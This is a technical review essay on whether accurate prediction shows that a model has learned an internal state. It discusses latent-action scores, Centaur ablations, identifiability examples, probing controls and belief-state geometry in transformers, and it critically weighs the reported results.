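Each model has ten scores, one for each of two targets in each of five rounds. Zhou and colleagues report the geometric mean of the ten and the worst. As a check, they first used the recorded action in place of the latent, and this gave a worst score of 0.174. They then tested five published models, and repeated the test on 2,060 transitions from five simulated tasks. In the simulator they could also decode an action from each latent, carry it out from the saved starting state, and check whether the result identified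 the right one of four possible actions, which guessing would do 25% of the time.

| Model | Robot data: mean | Robot data: worst | Simulation: mean | Right action identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLA | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.688 | 65.6% |
| LaWAM | 0.891 | 0.947 | 0.860 | 48.6% |
| LAPA | 0.922 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 50.4% |
| UniVLA | 1.009 | 1.077 | 1.010 | 25.4% |
| MVP-LAM | 1.095 | 1.157 | 0.988 | 26.8% |

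In the simulator, the models with lower scores also did better when the team carried out the decoded actions, which is good evidence that the score measures something about actions. But DiLA, LaWAM and LAPA all scored above 1 on one of the five tasks, inserting a peg, a failure that is not visible in the averages.

Comparing against the control route changed many of the conclusions. In one set of 50 comparisons, the latent route beat the state route 20 times, but lost to the control in 8 of those 20. In one of LAPA's comparisons, the latent route had a lower error than the state route (2.3075 × 10⁻⁴ versus 2.3113 × 10⁻⁴), but progress alone gave a still lower error of 2.2926 × 10⁻⁴.

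Zhou and colleagues trained a small correction to DiLA's latent, which lowered its mean score from 0.750 to 0.745 (lower is better). With resampling by episode, the 95% interval for the paired difference ran from −0.019 to 0.007, so the improvement could easily be chance.

The paper cautions that a score of 1 or more doesn't prove that a latent lacks information about the action, because the result depends on the targets, the controls and the type of predictor. A low score doesn't prove that the latent represents an action either. A latent that copied the target would score zero, and all five models receive the next frame, which shows the result of the action. One test of this kept the action and its effect on the robot fixed but moved an object in the next frame. DiLA's mean score rose from 0.744 to 0.989, so its latent partly reflected outcomes. LASR also did not predict how often a robot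 policy built on UniVLA would succeed. Over 500 simulated attempts, the correlation was −0.16, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.39.

These results provide little evidence about memory, because a latent action describes the step between two frames. DiLA normally receives sixteen frames, but when it received only the current frame and the next one, its mean score in simulation fell only from 0.688 to 0.685. Its good score evidently did not depend on a summary of earlier frames.

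### A gap caused by reloading weights

A gap sometimes appears because the two results being compared come from different versions of the network. Han and Qu described such a case in October 2026 in their study of World Machine, a network for time series. Its training method stores a latent state for every step of every sequence and updates them after each pass through the data. A new sequence has no stored states, so the network starts from zeros and builds them one step at a time.

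When Han and Qu reconstructed the states for sequences that did have stored ones, the two sets differed, mostly because they were computed with different weights. The stored states were computed with the final weights. At the end of training, the software reloaded a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from the training pass with the best validation score, and the reconstructed states were computed with that copy. Most of the difference is therefore not evidence that the stored states held something that one pass through the history could not recover.

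Han and Qu saved the final weights before the reload and used them to reconstruct the states again. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average amount by which one set of values must shift to match another. With the right weights, the distance across 8,000 validation windows fell by about nine tenths, from 0.0344 to 0.0031 in one training run and from 0.0376 to 0.0036 in another.

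This distance compares the overall spread of values and ignores which state belongs to which window. When Han and Qu compared the states window by window, the typical difference fell by 62%, from 0.36 to 0.14 in the first run and from 0.43 to 0.16 in the second. The remaining difference is much too large to be rounding error, and they don't know its cause. Their evidence comes from two runs on one artificial task, with errors 36% and 27% above the published figure, so the percentage reduction may be different elsewhere.

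The most reusable idea is to check a case where the answer is known. At the first step after the zero start, the stored and reconstructed states must be identical if the same weights produced both. The distance between them was about 0.000006 with the final weights but more than 0.10 with the reloaded weights, which showed that the reloaded weights had not produced the stored states.

### Testing Centaur without its instructions

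Centaur is a language model with 70 billion weights, fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It receives a transcript of an experiment, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose, and predicts their next choice. On held-out participants, it generally predicted better than models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This gap could arise because Centaur uses information about the task, or only because it uses patterns in the earlier choices, such as a habit of repeating the last one.

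*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reports that Centaur outperformed the specialised models even when the prompt described no task. When Xie and Zhu removed the choice history in other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models. They concluded that much of its advantage came from dependencies between successive choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur's predictions were best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to answer J, or deleted everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices remained. Its predictions were significantly better with the full prompt in every case, so the rest of the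 text did affect them.

Liu and Ding inferred that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The misleading instruction is weak evidence for this, because the transcript still showed participants pressing other keys, and a good predictor of those participants should ignore an instruction they weren't following. The results with choices alone are more informative, because they show that the specialised models were a weak baseline on two tasks, where a model with no information about the task could beat them.

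Oh and Gobet reported a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026). They trained smaller models on the same data and tested eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained as they removed information, where 1 means no loss and 0 means no better than chance. Without instructions, the average was 0.84. When they also replaced the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "some points", the average fell to −0.12. With only the choices and a list of allowed answers, it was −0.26.

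So these models did not rely on choice history alone, at least on average across experiments. A predictor that gave every answer equal probability would score 0, so the negative scores mean that the models put too much probability on wrong answers. The models had not been trained on such prompts, so the low scores reflect both the lost information and the models' own error on unfamiliar input. Measuring how much the choices alone can predict requires training a new model on only the choices.

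Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, did this with simulated participants whose decision rule was known. In one task, they chose repeatedly among four options whose rewards drifted over time. Xie trained some networks on choices and rewards and others on choices only. In the version where participants followed learned rewards and had no separate habit of repeating or switching, a language model's log loss was 0.392 with rewards and 0.475 without them, compared with 1.386 for guessing. The model could beat guessing without rewards because earlier choices partly reflected earlier rewards.

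The choice-only networks also beat four simple baselines in every version of the task. The baselines used how often participants chose each option, how often they repeated a choice, which choice tended to follow which, and the most useful earlier choice. Xie doesn't conclude that the networks had inferred the hidden rewards, since other regularities in the choices might explain the gap.

For the networks trained with rewards, Xie then swapped in another participant's rewards and left the choices unchanged. The log loss of the true decision rule rose by 2.07, but the language model's rose by only 0.19. A simple learning rule predicted the original choices less well than the language model (0.556 against 0.392), but its probabilities changed more like the true rule's. In a second task, where participants searched a grid for rewards, the language model did better on both measures. Each result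 comes from only one training run of the language model, so the ranking in either task is uncertain. The first task is still a clear counterexample to the idea that the better predictor must depend on the same information as the process it predicts.

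## Why does accurate prediction not identify an internal state?

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. A good predictor's internal state is generally not identifiable from its predictions. One reason is the emulation argument, that a large enough table can reproduce any finite run of behaviour. Even if we rule out tables, models with quite different latent states can make the same predictions.

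### Different hidden processes behind the same symbols

*Entropy-Rate Selection for Partially Observed Processes* (Kiriukhin, 2026) gives a small example. A process emits 0s and 1s, and each digit has two possible hidden states, called red and blue here. An observer sees the digit but not its colour. The next digit depends only on the current digit. After a 0, the process emits a 1 with probability a, and after a 1, it emits a 0 with probability b. It then draws a colour for the new digit, which is red with probability λ if the digit is 0 and μ if it is 1.

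Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. From either kind of 0, the process moves to a red 0 with probability 0.7λ and to a blue 0 with probability 0.7(1 − λ). If λ = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.35 and 0.35. If λ = 0.9, they are 0.63 and 0.07. Both pairs add up to 0.7, and an observer can measure only that sum. Kiriukhin proves that the visible sequence has the same probabilities for every λ and μ between 0 and 1, so infinitely many hidden processes generate it. Any rule for choosing one of them must use information that is not in the digits.

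A defender of prediction tests can reasonably answer that the colours make no difference to what comes next. If we group histories by everything that could follow, as Crutchfield and Jurgens do, we get only two groups, one for each digit. The visible probabilities determine these groups. We can therefore identify the smallest sufficient summary of a process from prediction data, but not the mechanism behind it.

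This answer correctly describes the process, but not necessarily what a trained network contains, because the network need not use the smallest summary. The colours might also matter outside the data. If red and blue 0s responded differently to an action that nobody took during training, two models that had predicted equally well until then could disagree completely about its effects.

### Models with more state than they need

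In the two-condition process, a network could count the 1s since the last 0 modulo four instead of modulo two. Counts of 0 and 2 would mean condition A, and counts of 1 and 3 would mean B. This network would make the same predictions as the tracker after every history, but it would store two bits when one is enough.

*When predict can also explain* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2024) studies this problem in neuroscience. Researchers who record many neurons at once often fit a model whose latent state should follow the activity of the underlying circuit. They can't observe the circuit's true state, so they usually judge the model by co-smoothing. In this test, the model infers its latent state at each moment from the activity of some neurons over a whole trial, then uses that state to predict the firing of other neurons in the same trial.

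Dabholkar and Barak built a "teacher" model whose true states they knew, to test what can be concluded from a high co-smoothing score. The teacher had four hidden states and moved through them in a cycle, with occasional errors. Each simulated neuron fired with a probability that depended on the current state. They then trained 400 "student" models, each with 6 to 15 states, on the teacher's output.

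All 400 students had high co-smoothing scores. The teacher's state could be decoded from every student with little error, and the error was smaller for students with better scores. Decoding a student's state from the teacher worked well for only some students, and the co-smoothing score barely predicted which. The students had learned the teacher's state, but many had also learned dynamics that the teacher lacked. One student whose state was hard to decode from the teacher had the correct four-state cycle plus an exit from it, which it took with probability 0.08. The exit did not hurt the student's predictions because the teacher also sometimes broke its cycle.

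The proposed remedy is a few-shot test, which freezes the student's latent state and fits a new readout from it to neurons not used in training, using only a few trials. Among students whose co-smoothing score was within 0.001 of the teacher's, those with superfluous dynamics did worse when the readout was fitted on six trials.

This is because each state needs its own estimate of how often a neuron fires. Suppose the true state stays the same for two time steps, and one student uses one state for both steps while another uses a separate state for each. If the neuron fires with probability p, then after K trials the first student's estimate has variance p(1 − p)/2K, because it averages 2K observations. The second student averages only K observations for each state, so the variance of each estimate is twice as large. The modulo-four counter has the same problem. Its count is 3 on only about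 5% of steps, so a sample of twenty digits would include that count about once.

With real neurons, there is no teacher to compare against. Dabholkar and Barak trained 200 models of one design and 120 of another on recordings from monkeys performing a maze task, then tried to decode each model's latent state from every other model's. A model with few extra features should be easy to decode from the rest, and they report that ease of decoding correlated with few-shot performance. The comparison assumes that different models acquire different extra features. If all the models shared an extra feature, perhaps because of their common design, it would look like part of the true state.

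So prediction can favour simpler latent states if the test penalises complexity. But the few-shot score only ranks models, so the top model may still have superfluous states, just fewer than its rivals.

### History bypass

The predictor in a network may also ignore the proposed latent state. Suppose a network for the two-condition process computes a state at each step, and its final layers receive both this state and the full list of digits. The state could be "unknown" at every step while the final layers make predictions by counting the 1s. The network would still reach the maximum accuracy of 0.769, even though the state held no information.

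*Textual Belief States for World Models* calls such a design leaky. It compares this with strict mediation, in which everything that affects the prediction, apart from the chosen action, must pass through the state. It proves that a leaky model can predict perfectly even when the mutual information between its state and the history is zero. The proof uses the construction just described, in which the state is a constant and the model predicts from the history.

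Under strict mediation, perfect prediction implies a sufficient state. If two histories lead to the same state, the model must make the same prediction for both. If that prediction is correct for both, the two histories must give the same probabilities for the next observation, so knowing which one occurred would not improve the prediction.

This proof works when the history determines the state. The proposition is also meant to cover states that the model draws at random, but it fails for those without a stronger assumption. In the two-condition process, a model could draw a digit as its state, using the correct probabilities for the next digit, and then predict that digit. Its predictions would be exactly right when averaged over the draws. But the state "1" would occur in both conditions, so knowing the history would still improve a prediction made from the state.

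A second result in the same paper avoids this problem by scoring the prediction from each state separately. Let z be the state, h the history, a the action and o the next observation, and let ε be the model's average log loss above the minimum that anyone could reach with the full history. Then

ε = I(o; h | z, a) + E[KL(p(o | z, a) ‖ p_model(o | z, a))].

The first term is the information about the next observation that the history contains and the state lacks. The second measures how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones given the state. Neither can be negative, so the missing information is at most ε. This bound is uninformative for the random-draw model, which often gives probability zero to the digit that comes next, making ε infinite.

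The equation also limits what we can infer about a model's state from poor predictions. A strictly mediated model can predict badly because its state lacks information or because its predictor uses a good state poorly.

#### Results in two text environments

*Textual Belief States* tested the idea in TextWorld, which generates text adventure games, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science tasks in text. Both show the player only part of the situation, but the software records all of it. The training data came from 2,287 recorded TextWorld games and 540 ScienceWorld games, and the test data came from another 439 and 60, respectively.

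The latent state was a written list of facts, such as which object was in which room. One language model wrote the state from the history, updated it after an action, and then described the next observation without seeing the history again. The usual gradient methods could not train the state directly because text is made of discrete words, so the researchers used reinforcement learning. They sampled several states for each history, several updates for each state and several predicted observations for each update, and rewarded those that led to accurate predictions.

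They scored both observations and states with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of listed facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that are listed. For a state, the correct facts were those the software needed to describe the next observation.

In the hardest TextWorld cases, the leaky models predicted observations about as well as the strict ones despite having less accurate states. With 4 billion weights, the leaky model's observation score was 0.633 and the strict model's was 0.614, while their state scores were 0.271 and 0.329. With 32 billion weights, the leaky model scored 0.693 on observations and 0.425 on state, compared with 0.706 and 0.531 for the strict model. The proposition shows that a bypass allows a useless state, but the leaky models' states in these experiments were far from empty and only less accurate.

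The paper's headline gain of 57% in state quality comes from the hardest ScienceWorld cases, where the state score rose from 0.365 to 0.574. This is weaker evidence about bypass, because the strict model also predicted much better there (0.728 against 0.356). The headline gain of 98% comes from predicting nine steps ahead in TextWorld. The full set of state scores, with the leaky model first and the strict model second, is more mixed:

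| Environment and weights | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 9 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 0.5 billion | 0.255, 0.291 (+14%) | 0.176, 0.252 (+43%) | 0.094, 0.111 (+18%) |
| TextWorld, 4 billion | 0.290, 0.305 (+5%) | 0.201, 0.277 (+38%) | 0.106, 0.210 (+98%) |
| TextWorld, 32 billion | 0.312, 0.331 (+6%) | 0.243, 0.308 (+27%) | 0.142, 0.247 (+74%) |
| ScienceWorld, 0.5 billion | 0.301, 0.331 (+10%) | 0.211, 0.250 (+18%) | 0.104, 0.145 (+39%) |
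| ScienceWorld, 4 billion | 0.502, 0.536 (+7%) | 0.251, 0.482 (+92%) | 0.218, 0.418 (+91%) |
| ScienceWorld, 32 billion | 0.557, 0.598 (+7%) | 0.298, 0.547 (+84%) | 0.263, 0.501 (+90%) |

The largest gain in the table, 98%, is a rise from a very low score to a low one. The paper's introduction gives a range from 5% at one step to 80% at nine, but none of the nine-step gains in the table is 80%. The gains also don't always grow with distance. Still, the strict model did better in all eighteen comparisons, and its percentage advantage was larger at nine steps than at one in every row.

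The gains may be larger at longer range because a leaky model can rely on the true history during training, but has to replace missing observations with its own guesses when it predicts several steps ahead. Earlier mistakes therefore stay in its input. A strict model carries forward only its state. Its errors remain bounded if each update shrinks the difference between a wrong state and the right one, but strict mediation doesn't guarantee that the learned updates will do this.

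#### What closing the bypass leaves open

Under strict mediation, accuracy tests whether the state is sufficient but not whether it is minimal, since a full copy of the history would pass, as would the modulo-four counter. *Textual Belief States* uses separate rewards to encourage short states, such as a penalty for repeated facts. In TextWorld, two of these rewards raised the ratio of history length to state length from 24 to 58 with little effect on accuracy.

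Accuracy also does not show what the state means. The main experiments restricted the facts to a vocabulary taken from the simulators, which let the researchers read and score the states. Without a restriction like this, a model could use "the door is open" to mean that the player holds a key, and its predictions would be just as good as long as the predictor interpreted the phrase the same way.

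The sufficiency result also covers only the next observation, and a state that is sufficient for that may not be sufficient for later ones.

### Why next-step tests are weak

Many tests of language models check only whether the model's top prediction is an allowed next item. In the two-condition process, a model that always predicts 1 would pass every time, because 1 is possible in both conditions.

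*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two stricter tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem about formal languages. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. The compression test takes pairs of histories that lead to the same state, such as 0 and 011 in the two-condition process, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after each. The distinction test takes pairs that lead to different states, such as 0 and 01, and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible after only one of them. For this pair, one such continuation is a 0, which can follow the first history but not the second.

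The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York. A model trained on shortest routes chose a legal next turn almost every time, but it passed the compression test for only about 10% of pairs and found about 20% of the continuations that separate different states. A model trained on random walks passed nearly all the distinction tests, but only about half of the compression tests. Because of these failures, forcing detours at 1% of turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

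In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what a trained model carries over to a new task. They fine-tuned models on small artificial datasets and measured whether each model gave similar answers for inputs with the same underlying state and different answers for inputs with different states. One transformer predicted the orbits of planets accurately, but after fine-tuning to predict the forces on the planets, it did not recover Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best described its answers were wrong and differed between samples of solar systems. In the board game Othello, models tended to treat positions alike if they had the same legal next moves, which is enough to predict a legal move but not to reconstruct the board.

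In principle, next-step prediction can be a strong test. If a model gives the correct probabilities for the next item after every possible history, multiplying them gives the correct probabilities for every longer continuation. The test is weaker when it checks only the most likely item, or averages over ordinary histories when the states differ mainly on rare ones. The fine-tuning results raise a further problem, because even a model that predicts orbits well may organise what it has learned in a way that doesn't help it predict forces.

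### Agents that succeed without their history

A task that appears to require memory can reward a policy that uses none. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, and all four share a reward for accurate predictions, so success seems to require a model of the other agents.

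The researchers trained recurrent agents and feed-forward agents, which carry no information from one step to the next. They also trained "blind" versions of both, which received no observations. The recurrent agents scored 9.97 with observations and 8.94 without them, while the feed-forward agents scored 9.59 and 9.23. A blind feed-forward agent has the same input at every step, so it can't adjust its choices to anything that happens. It can score 9.23 only because the agents trained together and learned to behave predictably.

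Replacing two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules broke these conventions. All four types of agent then scored between 4.0 and 4.8.

In a further experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside such partners from the start. Each partner repeated a cycle of actions, starting each episode at a random point, so an agent had to work out from its observations where the partner was in the cycle. Recurrent agents now learned to do this, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The statistical dependence of actions on observations and on the recurrent hidden state also rose. The same type of network had been able to use history before, but did so only when coordinating with its partners required it.

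Established benchmarks varied in the same way. Feed-forward agents matched recurrent ones in the card game Hanabi and outperformed them in a set of robot-movement tasks. Recurrent agents had a large advantage in SMAX, a simplified combat game with random starting positions. A high score on one of these benchmarks is therefore evidence of memory only if agents without memory score lower.

### Repeating the input to isolate state

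Accurate prediction of brain activity also doesn't show that a model has identified an internal state. People who watch the same film respond to it similarly, so a model can predict much of a person's brain activity from the film alone. In *State of Mind*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed this shared part using recordings of people who had watched the same film twice.

For each moment of the film, let d be the difference between a person's measured activity in the two viewings, and let d̂ be the difference between the model's predictions. The score is

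State = 1 − Σ‖d − d̂‖² / Σ‖d‖².

A model that uses only the film makes the same prediction both times, so d̂ and the score are both zero. The equivalent test in the two-condition process would compare 0111 with 01111. Both end in 111, so a last-3 table makes the same prediction for each, while a tracker predicts a 1 after the first and a 0 after the second.

The recordings covered four people, each of whom saw two of the test films twice. The models predicted one minute of activity at a time, and some also received up to three minutes of earlier recordings. The usual measure of success, the correlation between predicted and measured activity, gave a very different ranking from the State score:

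| Model | Earlier brain activity as input | Correlation | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | No | 0.320 | 0% |
| NeuroWorld | Yes | 0.239 | 0.4% |
| Linear forecaster | Yes | 0.294 | 2.6% |
| Spectator | Yes | 0.349 | 5.5% |

MIRAGE had a higher correlation than NeuroWorld although it never received any brain activity. Wei and colleagues changed the inputs to their Spectator model after training. Removing the film, removing the earlier brain activity, or substituting another person's activity gave correlations between 0.224 and 0.253, too close together to show which input had changed. The State scores were 5.5%, 0% and −5.1%, respectively. The negative score means that, with another person's activity, Spectator predicted the differences between viewings worse than if it had predicted no difference.

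Repeating the input is a good way to show that a model uses something besides the current input, but it can't show that the model uses a latent state. The linear forecaster scored 2.6% with no persistent state, predicting directly from earlier recordings. Even Spectator left about 94% of the variation between viewings unexplained, and the part it predicted could include slow drifts in the recordings as well as changes in the person.

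### When prediction does force a model to encode the state

If a test covers enough different predictions, a model cannot pass without keeping the information that separates the states. *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by defining a state as a complete list of answers to a fixed set of queries. In the two-condition process, the queries might include the probability that the next digit is 0 and the probability that the next two digits are both 1. Two conditions with the same answers to every query count as one state, so the colours in Kiriukhin's example do not create separate states under this definition.

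Their basic lemma is that if an encoder merges two states, any predictor that follows it must give the same answer for both, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the difference between the true answers. For example, suppose an encoder merged A and B, where the true probabilities of a 0 are 0.7 and 0. The best single answer would be 0.35, which is off by 0.35 in both cases.

The lemma is useful only if the test includes a query on which the merged states differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the ambiguity ω(r) of a set of test queries. It is the largest difference, over all possible queries, between two states whose answers to the test queries differ by no more than r. They prove that

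best prediction error ≤ best recovery error ≤ ω(2 × best prediction error),

where recovery means reconstructing the full list of answers from the encoder's output, and both errors are for the worst case. In the process that repeats 0, 0, 1, a test of the next digit alone has high ambiguity. Two positions agree perfectly on that digit and disagree completely on the one after, so perfect prediction guarantees nothing about recovery. Adding the second digit to the test removes the ambiguity.

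For continuous states, the number of queries matters too. Suppose that covering the set of states at precision r takes at most Cr^(−d) representative states, where d acts as a dimension, and that queries outside the encoder's input reveal at least a fraction α of any difference between states. Then for any sufficiently large m, some set of at most m test queries ensures that

recovery error ≤ (2/α) × prediction error + ((2 + α)/α) × (C²/2m)^(1/(2d)).

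Halving the last term takes 2^(2d) times as many queries, or 64 times as many when d is 3. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general method can improve on this rate if one set of queries has to work for every encoder.

These guarantees concern the worst error over all states, whereas experiments measure errors on a sample. To extend a result beyond the sample, researchers must know how well the sample covers the possible states and how sharply the model's predictions can change between sampled cases. In a test on recordings from animals' brains, Zhang and colleagues used a larger network's hidden state as a stand-in for the unknown true state. Training a smaller network to predict increased the share of variance explained (R²) in that stand-in by only 0.024 over the same network before training.

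Recovering a variable from a hidden state also shows only that some decoder exists. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer's hidden state normally encodes its whole history, so anything that can be computed from the history can be recovered from the hidden state, even before training.

#### What a successful agent has to remember

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for agents that choose actions. Suppose an agent is placed in one of several environments without being told which, and two of them look the same at some point but require different actions there. If the agent acts only on its memory and current goal, and performs nearly as well as possible in both environments, its memory must usually differ between them at that point.

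The proof first bounds how often the agent can choose a wrong action. Let ε be the agent's shortfall from the best possible total reward, ρ the minimum probability of reaching the critical point, γ^t the discount on rewards received at that time, and g the reward lost by a wrong action. The probability of a wrong action is then at most η = ε/(ργ^t g). No action is right in both environments, so an agent that usually chooses correctly in both must have a different distribution of memory in each. The total variation distance between these distributions is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are the bounds for the two environments. If each bound is 0.1, the distance is at least 0.8.

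Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a corridor that leads to a fork. In half of the episodes the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent must try them to find out. They trained each type of agent eight times. Agents without memory reached the correct end in 19% of test episodes, and recurrent agents in 75% or 78%, depending on whether they received their previous actions. A memoryless agent that was told whether the controls were swapped always succeeded.

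They also trained a probe to predict from each agent's activations whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, its accuracy was at chance for every agent. On later visits, it was at least 97% for agents with memory and still 50% for those without. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, because no agent can reliably choose the right action on its first visit, so the experiment is better seen as an illustration of the argument than as a test of the theorem.

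A second theorem gives conditions under which the memory contains a local model of the environment. If the memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, each of which depends on what happens at the next step, then the approximate probabilities of what each action would do can be decoded from it. Yamin and colleagues describe a similar earlier result by Richens, Everitt and Abel, which says that an agent that does well on a rich enough set of multi-step goals in one environment must have learned an approximate model of how that environment changes. In that work the agent is told its task, whereas the agents in ForkWorld have to discover the relevant facts from experience.

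In these theorems, "memory" means any function of the history, including an exact copy of part of it. In ForkWorld, a feed-forward network that received the last three steps as raw input was the most successful of the agents that had to discover the controls for themselves. It reached the correct end in 88% of episodes, more often than either recurrent agent, and the probe decoded the state of the controls from its activations with 97% accuracy on later visits.

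## What do probes of the hidden state add?

The probe in ForkWorld decoded a fact about the environment from the agents' activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. Probes can find differences between hidden states that don't show up in the next prediction, but they can also succeed for reasons unrelated to anything the model has learned.

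To probe a network trained on the two-condition process, a researcher runs it on many histories, records the activations a at one layer, and labels each record with the true condition. A linear probe then estimates

P(condition B) = σ(w · a + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to lower the probe's log loss, and leaves the network unchanged. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out episodes and compares it with simple guesses. Always answering A would be right 77% of the time.

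*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. The researchers put all the states from the same question in either the training set or the test set. Copying succeeded for only 17% of states in one model and 28% in another, so a probe that always predicted failure would look accurate. They therefore measured how well the probe ranked successful states above unsuccessful ones.

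### Controls for the input and the probe

A probe could identify the condition perfectly from the activations of a network that merely passed its input along, because a linear probe can work out the condition from the digits alone. Given only the last two digits, it can answer B after 01 and A otherwise, which is right 93% of the time. Given the full history, it can always be right by starting with the newest digit, subtracting the one before it, adding the one before that, and so on. Completed runs of 1s have even length and cancel out, so the total is 1 in condition B and 0 in condition A.

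The most direct control is to train the same probe on the raw history. Another is to probe an untrained network of the same design, whose random weights still carry the input forward. Researchers can also shuffle the labels across activation records. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels still beats guessing on held-out data, the test is flawed.

A fourth control addresses the probe's own ability to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang studied probes that identify parts of speech. Their control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar part-of-speech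 accuracy.

A linear probe would have high selectivity on the two-condition process even with no network involved. Applied to raw histories of twenty digits, the probe has only 21 adjustable numbers, so it can't memorise random labels for all 17,711 histories, but it can identify the true condition perfectly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

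Low selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on the control task, less than 20 percentage points below its score on the real one. The control task assigns each word a random tag, but the activations can still encode the word, and a probe can learn which tag goes with it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism, that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a lookup table of words is enough. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels, including those needed to describe the probe, so a probe that has to memorise its answers scores worse.

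### Conditional probing

Comparing a probe on activations with a separate probe on a baseline can hide what the activations add. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a representation that encodes part of speech only for words that can be more than one part of speech. A probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the words themselves, because most words are unambiguous, even though the representation supplies the information that the words lack.

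Their solution is to train one probe on the baseline B and another on B together with the activations Z. The gain is the difference in held-out log loss:

gain = loss(B) − loss(B, Z).

One test used ELMo, a language model with an input layer that ignores context and two later layers that use it. In the ordinary comparison, the first and second later layers gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits more information about parts of speech than the input layer. With conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds to the input layer, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the apparent decline from the first later layer to the second was therefore in information that the input layer already provided.

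A deterministic network's activations add no Shannon information to the full history, but the gain can still be positive because it measures the information a limited probe can use. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to decrypting a document, which adds no information but makes the document's topic far easier to identify.

Suppose a process emits two random binary digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first two digits determine the third, but a linear probe on them can't predict it better than guessing, so its log loss is one bit. If one of the network's activations records whether the two digits differ, a linear probe that also receives this activation can reduce the loss to zero. The activation therefore improves the linear probe's prediction by one bit, although it adds no Shannon information to the two digits. A probe with a hidden layer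 could compare the digits itself, so it would gain nothing from the activation.

The reverse happens in the two-condition process, where even an ideal tracker's activations would show no gain over the full history, because a linear probe can already find the condition from it. If the baseline used only the last ten digits, the activations could show a gain, but some of it would come from older digits that the baseline left out. Random weights can also produce useful combinations of inputs, so a positive gain is evidence of learning only if an untrained network shows a smaller one.

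### Belief states in a transformer

A probe can also predict the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each condition. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with small transformers trained to predict the next symbol. They computed the true belief state after every history using

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1).

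Here η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and x is the new symbol. Entry (i, j) of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that the process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying η by this matrix gives the probability of seeing x and ending in each state. Dividing by the denominator, in which 1 is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one. When the newcomer to the two-condition process first sees a 1, this division turns (3/13, 3/13) into (1/2, 1/2).

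The main process, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. Any state can emit any symbol, so an observer is never certain of the current state. The observer's belief consists of three probabilities, one for each state, that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible histories form a fractal.

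The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the final residual stream a to the true belief b, choosing W and c to minimise

Σ‖b − (Wa + c)‖².

The mapped points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. These controls show that the regression did not impose the fractal on arbitrary activations, but none of them tests how well the regression could recover the fractal from the raw history.

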